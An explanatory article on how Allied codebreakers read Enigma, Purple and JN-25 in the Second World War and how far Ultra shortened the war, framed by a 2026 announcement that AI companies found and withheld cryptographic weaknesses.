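# Secret codebreaking as a decisive intelligence advantage, from Ultra to AI

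## What is a secret codebreaking advantage?

Governments and armies encrypt their messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. One side has a secret codebreaking advantage when it can read or forge the other side's protected messages while the other side still trusts them. The best-known case comes from the Second World War. In early June 1941, codebreakers at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, broke the German navy's version of the Enigma cipher machine, and for eight months they read its signals almost as fast as the Germans sent them. The British used these signals to steer convoys away from waiting U-boats, and they told almost no one how they did it. The existence of Ultra, the British name for intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers, stayed secret until the 1970s, according to *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992). Harry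 Hinsley had worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence.

On 5 December 2026 two American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they would not publish the methods. The parallel with 1941 is loose in one important respect, because Britain also hid the break itself. Both cases still raise the question of how much one party can gain from reading what others think is secure, and for how long.

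### Codes, ciphers and keys

A code replaces whole words or names with agreed substitutes, usually listed in a codebook. In 1942 the Japanese navy wrote "AF" for Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. A cipher uses a rule to scramble letters (or, in a computer, bits), whatever they spell. Codebreaking, technically called cryptanalysis, means working out the content or the key of encrypted messages without having the key at the start. Both terms cover attacks on codes as well as ciphers.

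A cipher's algorithm is its general method, and its key is the particular value that a user feeds into it. Designers assume that the enemy knows the algorithm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards* rests all the protection on the secrecy of the key, because the algorithm may be public. German planners reasoned in the same way. They expected to lose Enigma machines in battle and relied on the settings, which changed every midnight, so a captured machine alone gave its captor very little. At one time they ran about fifty Enigma ciphers side by side, each with its own key, according to Hinsley's 1993 Cambridge talk, *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*.

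In a symmetric cipher, sender and receiver use the same key. Enigma worked like this, and so does the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used symmetric cipher today. The difficulty is getting the key to both ends. A navy can hand out key sheets in port, but an online shop never meets its customers to give them a key.

Public-key cryptography, which dates from the 1970s, solves that problem by giving each user two related keys, one that anyone may know and one that stays private. In a toy version of RSA, one of the main systems, the public key consists of the numbers 55 and 3. To encrypt the number 7, a sender cubes it to get 343, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 13. The receiver raises 13 to the power of 27, the private key, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 7. Anyone who can split 55 into 5 × 11 can work out the private key by multiplying 5 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get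 40, then finding a number that, when multiplied by 3 and divided by 40, leaves a remainder of 1. In real RSA, the number used in place of 55 usually has more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to split such numbers in a reasonable time.

A visit to a website normally uses both kinds of cryptography. The browser checks a digital signature, a public-key proof of the website's identity. The two computers then use public-key methods to agree on a shared key, and AES or a similar cipher protects everything after that. So an attacker who breaks the public-key part can recover the shared key or pose as the website, even if AES is secure.

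### Four ways to reach a message

A mathematical break exploits a flaw in the algorithm, so it works against everyone who uses that algorithm, however careful they are. Anthropic and OpenAI classify their own findings as mathematical breaks.

Users' mistakes can make a system breakable even if it is secure in theory. In August 1914, before the German victory over Russia at Tannenberg, Russian operators struggled with their simple cipher and kept resending messages, often in plain language. *Intelligence in War* (Elder, 2006) describes how German listeners picked up orders and marching schedules. Bletchley's first solutions of Enigma also depended on operators' errors. The modern counterpart is a programmer who implements a good algorithm badly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports such flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, and treats them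 separately from the flaws the company's AI model later found in the algorithms themselves.

An attacker who steals a key does not have to work it out mathematically. In 1941 the British took cryptographic material from the submarine U-110 and two German trawlers, and the British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* credits that material with the breaking of the naval Enigma. The Axis also obtained a copy of the cipher used by the American military attaché in Cairo.

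Rigging or hacking a device bypasses its encryption. Spyware can copy a message before the phone encrypts it, or a manufacturer can build a machine that leaks its key.

In practice attackers mix these methods. Hinsley said that, except for the air force keys, Bletchley had to capture keys before its machines could break in. The four methods differ most clearly in how the victim can recover. Someone whose key was stolen needs a new one, careless operators need discipline, and a rigged device must be discarded, but only a mathematical break forces every user to give up the cipher.

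### Weaknesses on paper and breaks in practice

Cryptographers measure a cipher's strength by the number of operations the best known attack needs. They write this number as a power of two, so adding 1 to the exponent doubles the work. In July 2026 Anthropic reported an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme then competing to become a US standard. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover the key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. A computer performing a billion such operations a second would take roughly 585 years to complete 2^64 of them and under five minutes to complete 2^38.

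Most published attacks are far less useful to a spy. In the same work, Anthropic's model made the best attack on a weakened version of AES 200 to 800 times faster. That version has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the full 10, and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2^105 texts of the attacker's choosing, a number with 32 digits. Another attack recovered the key of a cipher called LEA in under an hour on a desktop computer, but only for a version with 13 of the full 24 rounds. Even the HAWK result exposed nobody's messages, because no one had deployed the scheme and its larger key sizes remained impractical to attack. Researchers study weakened ciphers because a technique that works on them may later extend to the full version.

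A practical break must defeat the full cipher at the key sizes people use, with data an attacker can collect and within the attacker's budget. Anthropic and OpenAI did not say how much computation an attack would take using the weaknesses they announced in December. They said only that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

### Messages that can wait

An attacker who cannot read encrypted messages today can store them in the hope of reading them once a method exists, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later." NIST describes the threat in terms of quantum computers, which could break today's public-key systems if they were large enough, but any other new attack on those systems would work too. For internet traffic, the eavesdropper records both the opening exchange, in which the two computers agree on a key, and the encrypted conversation that follows. If the eavesdropper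 can later break the public-key system used in that exchange, they can recover the key and decrypt the conversation.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The value of these communications depends on how long they stay sensitive. Health records and national security information may need protection for decades, while an order to a submarine is out of date within days. Waiting helps a forger much less, because the forger has to fool someone who is relying on the signature at the time.

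### What "decisive" means

Historians use the word "decisive" for claims that vary widely in scope. A workable test is that intelligence was decisive for a result if the result would probably have been different without it, with everything else unchanged. The answer then depends on which result is being considered.

| Decisive for | What would have to be true | Where the claim stands |
|---|---|---|
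| A battle | The other side would probably have won the engagement, or it would not have taken place on those terms | Elder argues this for Midway in June 1942 |
| A campaign | Months of fighting in one theatre would have gone the other way | Hinsley argues this for the Atlantic in the second half of 1941 |
| The outcome of a war | The losing side would have won, or avoided defeat | Hinsley rejects this for Ultra |
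| Lasting dominance | The holder gains a superiority that rivals cannot undo, in peace as well as war | Neither historian claims this |

Hinsley's best-known thesis falls between the second and third rows. He held that Ultra shortened a war that the Allies would have won anyway.

The military historian John Keegan made the sceptical case in *Intelligence in war*, concluding that good intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for success, and that "willpower always counts for more than foreknowledge" in combat. At Midway the Americans knew the Japanese plan and still came close to losing, and Keegan thought that a little less intuition in one American squadron leader might have reversed the result. Elder replied that without the decrypts the American carriers would never have been lying in wait. The two positions are largely compatible, because Elder shows that the victory depended on foreknowledge,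 while Keegan shows only that foreknowledge did not guarantee it. Elder's point is the only one that bears on the counterfactual test, under which several factors, including luck, can each be decisive at once.

In *Intelligence in War*, a review of Keegan's book, Warner also objected that Keegan wrote about intelligence for commanders in battles and campaigns but left out strategic intelligence, which presidents and prime ministers use to shape policy. A government that reads a rival's diplomatic messages may gain a great deal without affecting any battle.

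### The chain from intercept to advantage

At any of these levels, a broken cipher gives an advantage only if five things happen, and each of them failed or nearly failed at least once during the war.

1. *Intercept the message.* Until the end of 1943 German air and ground forces in western Europe still used landlines. Allied planners preparing the invasion of France had to learn about German reinforcements from agents, resistance groups, captured documents and aerial photographs.
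2. *Break it in time.* During the first half of the battle of Gazala, in Libya in 1942, Bletchley decrypted the German army's Enigma at least a week late, and the German commander, Erwin Rommel, won a resounding victory. Hinsley considered Enigma useless after a week. Messages between the highest German commands dealt with longer-term matters and kept their value for about a month.
3. *Understand it.* American codebreakers could read that the Japanese meant to attack "AF" without being sure where AF was. They arranged for Midway to report, in plain language, a shortage of fresh water. A Japanese signal soon noted that AF was short of water.
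4. *Act on it.* In May 1941 the British had full details of the German plan to invade Crete and lost the island all the same, though they made the Germans pay heavily for it. People at Bletchley felt at the time that commanders had wasted the material. Hinsley later thought that this judgement was possibly wrong.
5. *Leave the enemy unaware.* Before the British attacked one of Rommel's supply ships, they arranged for an aircraft or submarine to sight it, so that the Axis had an innocent explanation for the loss.

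If each of the five links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time. A better method of attacking ciphers strengthens only the second link.

Keegan also counts five stages: acquisition, delivery, acceptance, interpretation and implementation. He gives more weight to the internal problem of getting a commander to believe the report. He has no separate stage for concealment, which makes sense for intelligence in general, since a scout's report keeps much of its value even if the enemy saw the scout, but codebreaking depends far more on concealment.

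### Why secrecy is part of the advantage

An army that learns of an enemy's new tank or bomb must still design, build and deliver a defence against it, whereas a navy that learns that the enemy reads its cipher can change the cipher. In 1943 the German U-boat command knew about the Allied escort carriers and long-range aircraft in the Atlantic, but knowing about them did not save its submarines. By contrast, when the U-boats switched from a three-wheel to a four-wheel Enigma, Bletchley could not read their traffic from February to December 1942. The Germans made this change without knowing that the British had been reading the old version. Hinsley judged that firm evidence of the break would have led them to take "not easy but not impossible steps" to secure the whole system.

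Replacing a broken code can come too late. The Japanese navy replaced its code on 28 May 1942, a week before Midway, but the Americans already had the plan. A new cipher also can't protect messages that an enemy has already recorded under the old one. Replacement has become slower in one respect, because the same public-key systems are now built into an enormous amount of equipment, and the NSA has warned that some of what organisations buy today may be impossible to secure later. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, who know what they found, don't expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, newer public-key methods meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers, until the first half of 2027. A break that its victims discover today could therefore stay useful for months or years against whoever is slowest to change.

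## How did the Allies read Enigma and the Japanese codes?

The best-known Allied breaks were of three enemy systems. The German armed forces used Enigma, a portable cipher machine. Japan's main embassies used a larger machine that the Americans named Purple. The Japanese navy used JN-25, a codebook whose numbers clerks disguised by adding other numbers. All three had too many possible keys to try one by one. The codebreakers broke each system by finding a part of the key that they could solve while ignoring the rest.

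### How Enigma scrambled a letter

Enigma had 26 keys, like a typewriter, and 26 small lamps marked with letters. Pressing a key lit the lamp for the cipher letter. Marian Rejewski, the mathematician who first worked out the wiring of the military machine, describes the path of the current from key to lamp in *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*.

1. *Plugboard.* Cables on the front of the machine swapped letters in pairs. With a cable between A and X, pressing A sent the current on as X.
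2. *Rotors.* The current then crossed three rotating discs. Each disc had 26 contacts on either face and irregular wiring between them, so each one scrambled the alphabet again.
3. *Reflector.* A fixed disc at the far end joined its contacts in 13 pairs and sent the current back through the rotors along a different path.
4. *Plugboard again.* The current passed through the cables a second time and lit a lamp.

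The right-hand rotor turned one step, a twenty-sixth of a circle, with every key press, so typing AAAA usually lit several different lamps. It moved the middle rotor one step every 26 letters, and the middle rotor moved the left-hand one far less often. A movable ring on each rotor set the point at which that rotor moved the next one.

The reflector connected letters in pairs, so if A came out as D, then D came out as A. The receiver could therefore decrypt a message by typing the ciphertext into a machine with the same settings. The drawback was that no letter could come out as itself, because the current could not return along the wire that had brought it.

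A printed table gave operators the rotor order, ring positions and plugboard pairs for each day of the month. For each message, the operator also picked a three-letter message key, which was the starting position of the rotors.

### Why 160 billion billion keys were not enough

On the common wartime army machine, an operator chose three rotors out of five and put them in order, which gave 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possibilities. Three rotors with 26 starting positions each gave 26³ = 17,576 more. Miller (2019), in *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, counts 150,738,274,937,250 ways to connect ten pairs of letters on the plugboard, the standard number from 1941. Multiplied together:

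60 × 17,576 × 150,738,274,937,250 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰

Miller's own total is about 10²³, because he also counts the 676 ring positions that affect how the rotors step. He quotes a German cryptographer who thought a solution was "far removed from practical possibility", provided the army distributed its keys correctly.

A computer testing a billion settings a second would need about 5,000 years to test all 1.6 × 10²⁰ Enigma settings. The plugboard accounts for nearly all of them. Without it there are 60 × 17,576 = 1,054,560 settings, which the same computer would test in about a thousandth of a second. The Germans added the plugboard because the commercial machine, with three rotors and 105,456 settings, seemed too weak.

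But the plugboard made the same swaps all day. It relabelled the letters without changing the underlying pattern of the rotors. A codebreaker who found a feature of the traffic that relabelling did not change would have to search only the million rotor settings. Polish codebreakers found one such feature in the 1930s, and Alan Turing found another at Bletchley Park.

### The Polish reconstruction

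In September 1932 the Polish Cipher Bureau hired three mathematics graduates, Rejewski, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski. That autumn it gave Rejewski several dozen intercepted army messages a day and a commercial Enigma, which had different rotors from the army's machine and no plugboard. He did not know how the army had wired its rotors, and there are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to wire a single rotor.

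He exploited a weakness in German procedure. Operators set their machines to the day's common starting position, typed the three-letter message key twice in case of bad reception, and put the six encrypted letters at the head of the message. The first and fourth letters therefore always stood for the same unknown letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth.

Rejewski's example has three messages beginning DMQ VBN, VON PUY and PUC FMQ. The first letter of each message leads to the fourth, so D leads to V, V to P and P to F. With enough messages from one day (he mentions 60 in one article and 80 in another), the chain returns to D, forming a cycle of ten letters, DVPFKXGZYO. The other sixteen letters form a second cycle of ten, two cycles of two and two of one.

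Rejewski proved that cycles of the same length must come in pairs because Enigma swapped letters two by two. He also proved that two letters the machine swaps must lie in different cycles of equal length. On the day in his example, A and S were the only one-letter cycles, so a message key that began with A must have been enciphered to begin with S. Rejewski guessed that lazy operators chose keys such as AAA. Of three message openings that began with S, only SYX SCW could stand for AAA, and on that assumption many others deciphered to BBB and CCC. He could now work out every message key of the day without knowing how the machine was wired.

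He then wrote the machine as a set of equations. A permutation is a rearrangement of the alphabet, and permutations can be multiplied by carrying out one after another. In Rejewski (1980), *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher*, the scrambling of the first letter is

A = S P N P⁻¹ Q P N⁻¹ P⁻¹ S⁻¹

Here S is the plugboard, N the right-hand rotor, P a shift by one letter to allow for the rotor's turning, and Q everything further left, which usually stays still for six letters. An exponent of −1 means the step is done in reverse. The next five letters give the same equation with P², P³ and so on. He knew the left-hand sides, but he never found out whether six such equations with three unknowns could be solved on their own.

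In December 1932 a French intelligence officer, Gustave Bertrand, sent Warsaw the German key tables for September and October. These gave Rejewski the plugboard settings, leaving N and Q as the unknowns. He multiplied neighbouring equations and got products that all contained the same expression in Q, so he could eliminate that expression and solve for N.

Rejewski's results made no sense at first because he had assumed the wires from the keyboard entered the rotors in the order of the keys, QWERTZU, as on the commercial machine. The Bureau nearly dropped the project again. Around the new year he tried alphabetical order and immediately worked out the wiring of the right-hand rotor. Dillwyn Knox, who led the British work on Enigma, had been stuck on the same problem, and it was the first thing he asked about when he met the Poles in 1939.

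The key tables also helped because they covered September and October, which fall in different quarters. The Germans then changed the rotor order every quarter, so a different rotor was on the right in each month. Rejewski used the same method on both rotors. He later called the French documents the decisive factor. He also found another method in theory, which needed two days with the same rotor settings but different plugboard settings. Such a pair would probably have turned up within several hundred days, but he doubted that his superiors would have waited.

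### Keeping up with the daily keys

Knowing the wiring did not reveal the day's settings, which the Poles first searched for by hand. They then exploited a weakness in the plugboard. It relabelled letters, which changed the letters in a cycle but not the cycle's length, so the pattern of cycle lengths depended only on the rotors. There were just 105,456 rotor settings, and the Poles took over a year to catalogue them using the cyclometer, a device they had designed. After that, finding a day's key took 10 to 15 minutes. In a two-week test in early 1938, they read 75% of the Enigma messages that Polish stations intercepted.

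The Germans replaced the reflector in November 1937, and the Poles had to redo their finished catalogue. On 15 September 1938 the Germans told operators to choose a new starting position for every message, which made the catalogue useless for nearly all traffic. Within a week or two the Poles had worked out two replacements. One was a set of perforated sheets, laid over each other until a single hole showed through. The other was an electrical machine they called a bomb, which drove the rotors of six Enigmas together through all 17,576 positions in about two hours. A Warsaw factory had built six bombs by November.

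On 15 December 1938, the Germans issued two extra rotors, which raised the number of rotor orders from 6 to 60. The Poles recovered the new wiring because the Nazi party's security service had begun using the new rotors while still following the old message procedure. Rejewski described the new rotors as increasing the amount of work without changing its nature, but the Poles could not afford the equipment for it. They needed ten times as many machines and 58 more sets of 26 sheets, with about a thousand holes in each sheet. Until they had them, they could read army messages only on the one day in ten when the Germans used the three original rotors.

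In Warsaw on 25 and 26 July 1939, the Poles gave the British and French, who had not got past the first difficulties, their methods and copies of the Enigma machine they had reconstructed. Germany invaded Poland five weeks later, and the Polish codebreakers fled to France. They and the British codebreakers at Bletchley used Zygalski's sheets, now made in Britain, to find daily keys, which they exchanged across the Channel. Bletchley found 83% of the keys and the Poles found 17%.

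### Cribs and the bombe

During 1940 the Germans stopped encrypting the message key twice, which made the sheets useless. Turing had already designed an attack that did not depend on the double encryption. It used a crib, which is a guess at the original text of part of an encrypted message. The Poles had used a very short crib, ANX, because most messages began with the German word "an" ("to") followed by X for a space.

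A codebreaker has to work out where in the message the guessed words, or crib, lie. The rule that no letter encrypts to itself helps. The codebreaker slides the crib along the cipher text and rules out any position where a letter lines up with itself. At a wrong position, each letter has a 25 in 26 chance of passing this test, so a 20-letter crib passes with probability (25/26)²⁰, or about 46%. The test therefore rules out slightly more than half of the wrong positions before anyone uses a machine. With a 100-letter crib, it would rule out 98%.

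Codes and Ciphers' *Enigma and the Bombe* gives an example that uses the crib SPRUCHNUMMERXEINS, "message number one", with X again as a space:

```
Position                     7                         16 17
Cipher     J  Y  C  Q  R  P  R  Y  D  E  M  C  J  M  R  S  R
Crib       S  P  R  U  C  H  N  U  M  M  E  R  X  E  I  N  S
```

Position 7 links N with R, position 16 links N with S, and position 17 links S with R. These links form a loop from R through N and S back to R. To test one rotor order and starting position, suppose the plugboard joins R to A.

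- At position 7 the current then enters the rotors as A. Say they turn A into K. Since the result after the plugboard was N, the plugboard must join K to N.
- At position 16, N therefore enters as K. Say the rotors turn K into T. Then T must belong to S.
- At position 17, S enters as T. Say the rotors turn T into F. Then F must belong to R.

But the plugboard can join R to only one letter, and the starting assumption was that it joined R to A. So either that assumption or the rotor position is wrong.

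Checking all 26 possible partners for R at each of a million rotor settings was impractical by hand, so the bombe did it electrically. It contained many sets of Enigma rotors, which operators wired together to match the loops. A voltage applied to the wire for "R joined to A" travelled round the loop and came back on the wire for "R joined to F", then went round again from there. At a wrong rotor position, the voltage usually spread to all 26 wires, meaning that every possible partner for R led to a contradiction. At the right position it could not, because the wire for R's true partner led only back to itself. The bombe then stopped, and staff checked the result by hand.

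So one wrong guess about the plugboard could eliminate all 26, and the search never had to go through the enormous number of plugboard settings. A wrong guess survives a single loop about one time in 26. The crib above has three independent loops among the letters connected to R, since C and R also face each other three times. By a rough estimate, 26 × (1/26)³, or one in 676, of the wrong rotor positions would pass, leaving about 26 false stops for each rotor order. Gordon Welchman, another Bletchley mathematician, reduced these further by adding wiring that used the fact that if R is joined to A, A is also joined to R. The wartime account quoted in Sale's *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II* chiefly credits the bombe to Turing, Welchman and Harold Keen, the engineer who turned the design into a working machine.

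Carter's *The Turing Bombe* reports that the British built more than 200 bombes and that output peaked at about 4,000 messages a day. It compares the operation to a production line.

### Why the naval Enigma was harder

The German navy added three rotors of its own to the army's five, which gave 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 possible rotor orders. Its handling of message keys gave it greater protection. Naval operators took groups of letters from a book instead of making up their own, then disguised them by hand using printed tables that replaced one pair of letters with another. Without those tables, Bletchley could not work out the rotors' starting positions from the beginning of a message.

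This was why the papers from U-110 and the two trawlers mattered so much in 1941. A captured list of daily settings expired at the end of the month, but the letter-pair tables stayed in force much longer. The tables also let Turing's section compare messages by a statistical method called Banburismus, which was related to an idea Różycki had used for the Poles. When two German texts are written one above the other, the same letter appears in the same place about twice in every 26 letters, even after encryption if both messages used the same settings. Texts encrypted with unrelated settings match only about once in every 26. By counting such matches, codebreakers could rule out many of the 336 rotor orders before they used a bombe.

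On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor. Cipher Machines and Cryptology explains that the German navy fitted it into the old casing by using a thinner reflector. The new rotor did not turn during a message, so it multiplied the number of starting positions by only 26, but every bombe run would still have taken 26 times as long, and Bletchley was already short of bombes. Bletchley had also lost a source of cribs when the U-boats received a new edition of the short codebook for weather reports. These changes kept the British from reading the traffic for ten months.

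Bletchley Park regained access to the U-boats' Enigma signals in December 1942. In October, a British boarding party had taken the new weather codebook from the sinking U-559, and two of its members drowned. The codebook again gave the codebreakers cribs, which were passages of probable plain text they could match against encrypted signals. The U-boats' new Enigma machine had a fourth rotor, but in one position it worked exactly like the old three-rotor machine, so that U-boats could still communicate with stations that had not changed over. The U-boats sent their weather reports in that position. Bletchley could solve these reports on its existing bombes, the machines it used to find Enigma settings, and then needed to try only 26 positions of the fourth rotor to read the day's other signals.

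### Purple: a machine nobody had seen

William Friedman supervised the US Army's attack on Purple and described it in an October 1940 account, now public as NSA's *Preliminary Historical Report on the Solution of the "B" Machine*. Japan began using Purple on 20 February 1939. Friedman's team knew the date beforehand because Tokyo had announced it in an older system that they could read.

The older machine, which the Americans called Red, also gave the team a starting point. It had at first scrambled the six vowels (counting Y) among themselves and the twenty consonants among themselves. In *PURPLE Revealed*, Freeman, Sullivan and Weierud attribute this split to telegram prices, because companies charged double for text that nobody could pronounce. Purple no longer kept the vowels together, but it still divided the alphabet into groups of six and twenty letters. The six usually appeared noticeably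 more or less often than the others, so the team could identify them. By 10 April 1939, seven weeks after Purple's introduction, the team could decipher those six letters in almost any long message.

A partly deciphered English text then looked like this, with dots for the unknown letters:

```
.HE.A.A.E.E...ER..E..REQ.E....HA.
```

Guessing a phrase such as THE JAPANESE GOVERNMENT REQUESTS THAT was much harder in Japanese, and the clerks also used many abbreviations. When a few words suggested that an embassy was quoting an English document, the team searched government files for the original. Several times they found it and could fill in 90 to 95% of a message.

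The other twenty letters took another seventeen months to solve. Purple used stepping switches from automatic telephone exchanges instead of rotors. Each switch connected an input to 25 outputs in turn. One switch handled the group of six letters and repeated every 25 letters. The twenty passed through three banks of switches in series, which repeated only after 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 letters. An Enigma rotor keeps the same wiring as it turns, but each position of a stepping switch has its own wiring, so methods that had worked on rotor machines failed on Purple. The cipher text contained even fewer repeated sequences than random letters would have, and Friedman's team suspected that this pattern would eventually reveal how the machine worked.

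The team needed several messages encrypted in exactly the same way. Japanese clerks chose among 120 starting settings and changed the plugboard daily, so among a thousand or more messages, only about half a dozen pairs shared both the setting and the plugboard. The team therefore found six messages that shared a setting on different days and converted them to a common alphabet. On the afternoon of 20 September 1940, Genevieve Grotjan spotted repeated sequences in tables made from these messages. Frank Rowlett, who led the daily work with Robert Ferner, rushed to show Friedman. A week later the team handed in its first two translations.

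The team then had to build a Purple machine without having seen one. According to the NSA, Leo Rosen, an engineer on the staff, had recognised the right kind of telephone switch while leafing through an electrical supply catalogue. The American copy used 13 of them. Any machine that produced the same substitutions could decrypt the messages, whether or not it looked like the Japanese original. By mid-October the team had solved over a third of the 120 starting settings, and the daily work had been reduced to finding the plugboard connections.

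### JN-25: stripping off the numbers

The Japanese navy's main code used books instead of a machine. A clerk looked up each word or phrase in a codebook and replaced it with a five-digit number. For each code number, he then took a random-looking five-digit number, called an additive, from a second book and added the two without carrying, so that 9 + 9 gave 8. These are some of the groups from an example in Sinclair (2004), *JN-25 fact sheet*, that reports when the aircraft carrier *Kaga* will arrive.

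| Meaning | Code number | Additive | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| from | 21936 | 02923 | 23859 |
| *Kaga* | 01905 | 00989 | 01884 |
| estimated time of arrival | 87039 | 28959 | 05988 |
| 19th | 64527 | 90024 | 54541 |
| 2130 | 11520 | 23693 | 34113 |

If every additive had been random and used only once, this would have been a one-time pad, which nobody can break. But the Japanese had to reuse additives, because the book had only 30,000 entries, later 50,000, and they kept it for months. In 1941 the US Navy's unit in Washington alone received about 7,000 different JN-25 messages a month. Even at twenty groups each, those would have needed 140,000 additives a month.

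The codebreakers exploited the reuse of additives. Each message contained a disguised group that indicated where in the additive book the receiver should begin. By solving these groups, analysts could line up messages that had used the same stretch of the book, so that every number in a column had the same additive. Subtracting one number in a column from another removed the additive and left the difference between two code numbers.

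Every valid code number was divisible by three so that a receiving clerk could spot transmission errors, which also made the codebreakers' job easier. An analyst could guess an additive, subtract it from every number in the column and check whether all the results were divisible by three. A wrong guess would pass for any one message about a third of the time. With twelve messages in the column, it would pass for all of them about once in 530,000 tries.

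The codebreakers then had to work out what each number meant. In the autumn of 1940, American analysts realised that JN-25 built its codes for numerals in the same way as an older naval code whose book they already had, and in a single day they obtained the groups for 0 to 999. For the rest, they relied on routine messages that followed a fixed form. NSA's *JN-25* (2021) lists requests to enter port, convoys' daily positions and medical reports as examples. Japanese clerks had orders to start encoding in the middle of a message, to hide its predictable opening, and to work steadily through the additive book. Many ignored both orders, and so many began on the book's first pages that, by Sinclair's account, 10,000 of the 50,000 additives were enough to attack 60% of the messages.

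The US Department of Defense's *Battle Midway* says the Americans could read 10 to 15% of the JN-25 code before Pearl Harbor, while the naval records that Sinclair used show that the Washington unit read no JN-25 messages in 1941. The two accounts are probably compatible. On 1 December 1941, Washington had recovered about 3,800 meanings in the codebook then in force, or 11% of its 33,333 possible numbers. Because many numbers had two meanings, this was only about 7% of the roughly 55,000 meanings in use. The additives were also changing, and intercepts took between two weeks and two months to reach Washington by ship and train, so the partly recovered codebook did not provide current intelligence.

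By 10 March 1942 the list had grown to 10,247 groups, of which the analysts considered only 3,522 confirmed. The list was already useful because they had recovered the most common groups first. Someone who could read only "*Kaga*", "arrival" and "19th" in the example would still have learned something worth knowing. The place name "AF" began to appear in partly decrypted messages like this.

### What the breaks had in common

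| System | When the Allies could read it | What cut them off or slowed them |
|---|---|---|
| German army and air force Enigma | Poland from early 1933, Britain from 1940 | New message procedures in September 1938 and 1940; two more rotors in December 1938 |
| Atlantic U-boat Enigma | Britain from June 1941 | The fourth rotor, from February to December 1942 |
| Purple | The United States from late September 1940 | A different plugboard setting every day |
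| JN-25 | The United States, in part, from early 1942 | New codebooks in December 1940 and May 1942; new additive books every few months |

The number of possible keys misled the designers because it measures a cipher's strength only if an attacker has to get every part of the key right at once. A lock with three dials of 100 numbers has a million combinations, but a thief who can feel when each dial is right needs at most 300 tries. Codebreakers used cycle lengths and crib loops to find Enigma's rotor settings before its plugboard settings. With Purple they could solve six letters before the other twenty, and with JN-25 they could remove the additives before they knew what any code number meant.

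The importance of captured or stolen material varied widely. Rejewski might not have solved Enigma without the French documents, and the Allies needed new captures to read naval Enigma when the codebooks changed. Friedman's team solved Purple without any part of the machine, though they depended on finding the English originals of some messages. Operators' mistakes helped the codebreakers in every case except perhaps Purple, where the clerks' procedures were good and the main weakness was the machine's design.

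Applying the mathematics took far more people than working it out. In 1933 the Poles kept up with Enigma using three mathematicians and five or six clerks. By December 1941 the US Navy had about 738 people in communications intelligence, most of them intercepting signals or locating transmitters, and it still could not read current JN-25 traffic. The Washington section working on Japanese naval and diplomatic codes grew from 10 people in early 1941 to 41 a year later. On 18 March 1942 it received orders to decrypt current JN-25 traffic, and within weeks it had set up a production line. One person logged the message, another worked out where the additives began, another stripped them off and a fourth wrote in the Japanese meanings for a translator. IBM punched-card machines searched for repeated numbers. The Americans and the British unit at Singapore had also pooled their results in 1941.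 They had recovered different parts of the codebook, so each roughly doubled its total, according to the NSA.

The codebreakers had to keep starting again, but seldom from nothing, because the Germans and Japanese usually changed one part of a system at a time. On 1 December 1940, just as the Americans hoped to begin reading current messages, the Japanese navy introduced a new JN-25 codebook but kept the old additive book for another two months. Analysts could use additives they had already recovered to strip the new messages down to their code numbers, and then start working out the new codebook. A complete change was hard to arrange across an ocean. The next codebook was dated July 1941, and the navy planned to introduce it around 1 May 1942. It came into force on 28 May, which gave the Americans nearly four more weeks with a book they could partly read.

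## How much did codebreaking change the war?

In his 1993 Cambridge talk, Hinsley estimated that Ultra had shortened the war by at least two years and probably by four. According to the British Academy's memoir of him, he also gave a lower estimate of one year for certain and perhaps two. Any such estimate depends on a chain of guesses about how the war would have gone without Ultra.

### Hinsley's war without Ultra

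Hinsley's argument in the 1992 lecture starts with Egypt. By July 1942 Rommel had driven the British back to El Alamein, about 65 miles from Alexandria. Bletchley was by then reading his army's Enigma keys with an average delay of a day, and the British commander, Claude Auchinleck, thought that without Ultra Rommel "would certainly have got through to Cairo". If the Allies had lost Egypt, they would also have lost Malta. Hinsley reckoned that they would then have cleared North Africa in the summer of 1944 at the earliest, instead of May 1943, and would have had to postpone Overlord, the invasion of Normandy in June 1944.

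The Allies might instead have ignored the Mediterranean and gone straight for France. The date of the landing would then have depended on shipping. Hinsley thought that Ultra alone had stopped the U-boats from dominating the Atlantic in the second half of 1941 and again in the winter of 1942–43. Without it, he expected the Allies to win eventually by building ships and sinking submarines, but too late to land in 1944. He thought 1946 was a reasonable guess for the landing.

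Even a delay of a few months would have been risky, because a landing in the spring of 1945 would have faced finished coastal defences, jet aircraft, new types of U-boat and a full V-weapon offensive against Britain. The planners would also have known much less about the defenders. In 1944 they had an accurate picture of the 58 German divisions in the west, with two exceptions. They did not know exactly where the 21st Panzer Division was, and Hinsley blamed this for the failure to take Caen in the first two days. They also missed an infantry division on the coast, which delayed the advance from Omaha and Gold beaches.

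This chain of reasoning supports a late landing better than a four-year extension of the war. Germany surrendered eleven months after the real Overlord. If the Allies had landed in mid-1946 and the campaign had taken as long, the war would have ended in 1947, two years later than it did. A four-year extension would have taken it to 1949. But the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, three months after Germany's surrender, and a Germany still fighting would have been an obvious target.

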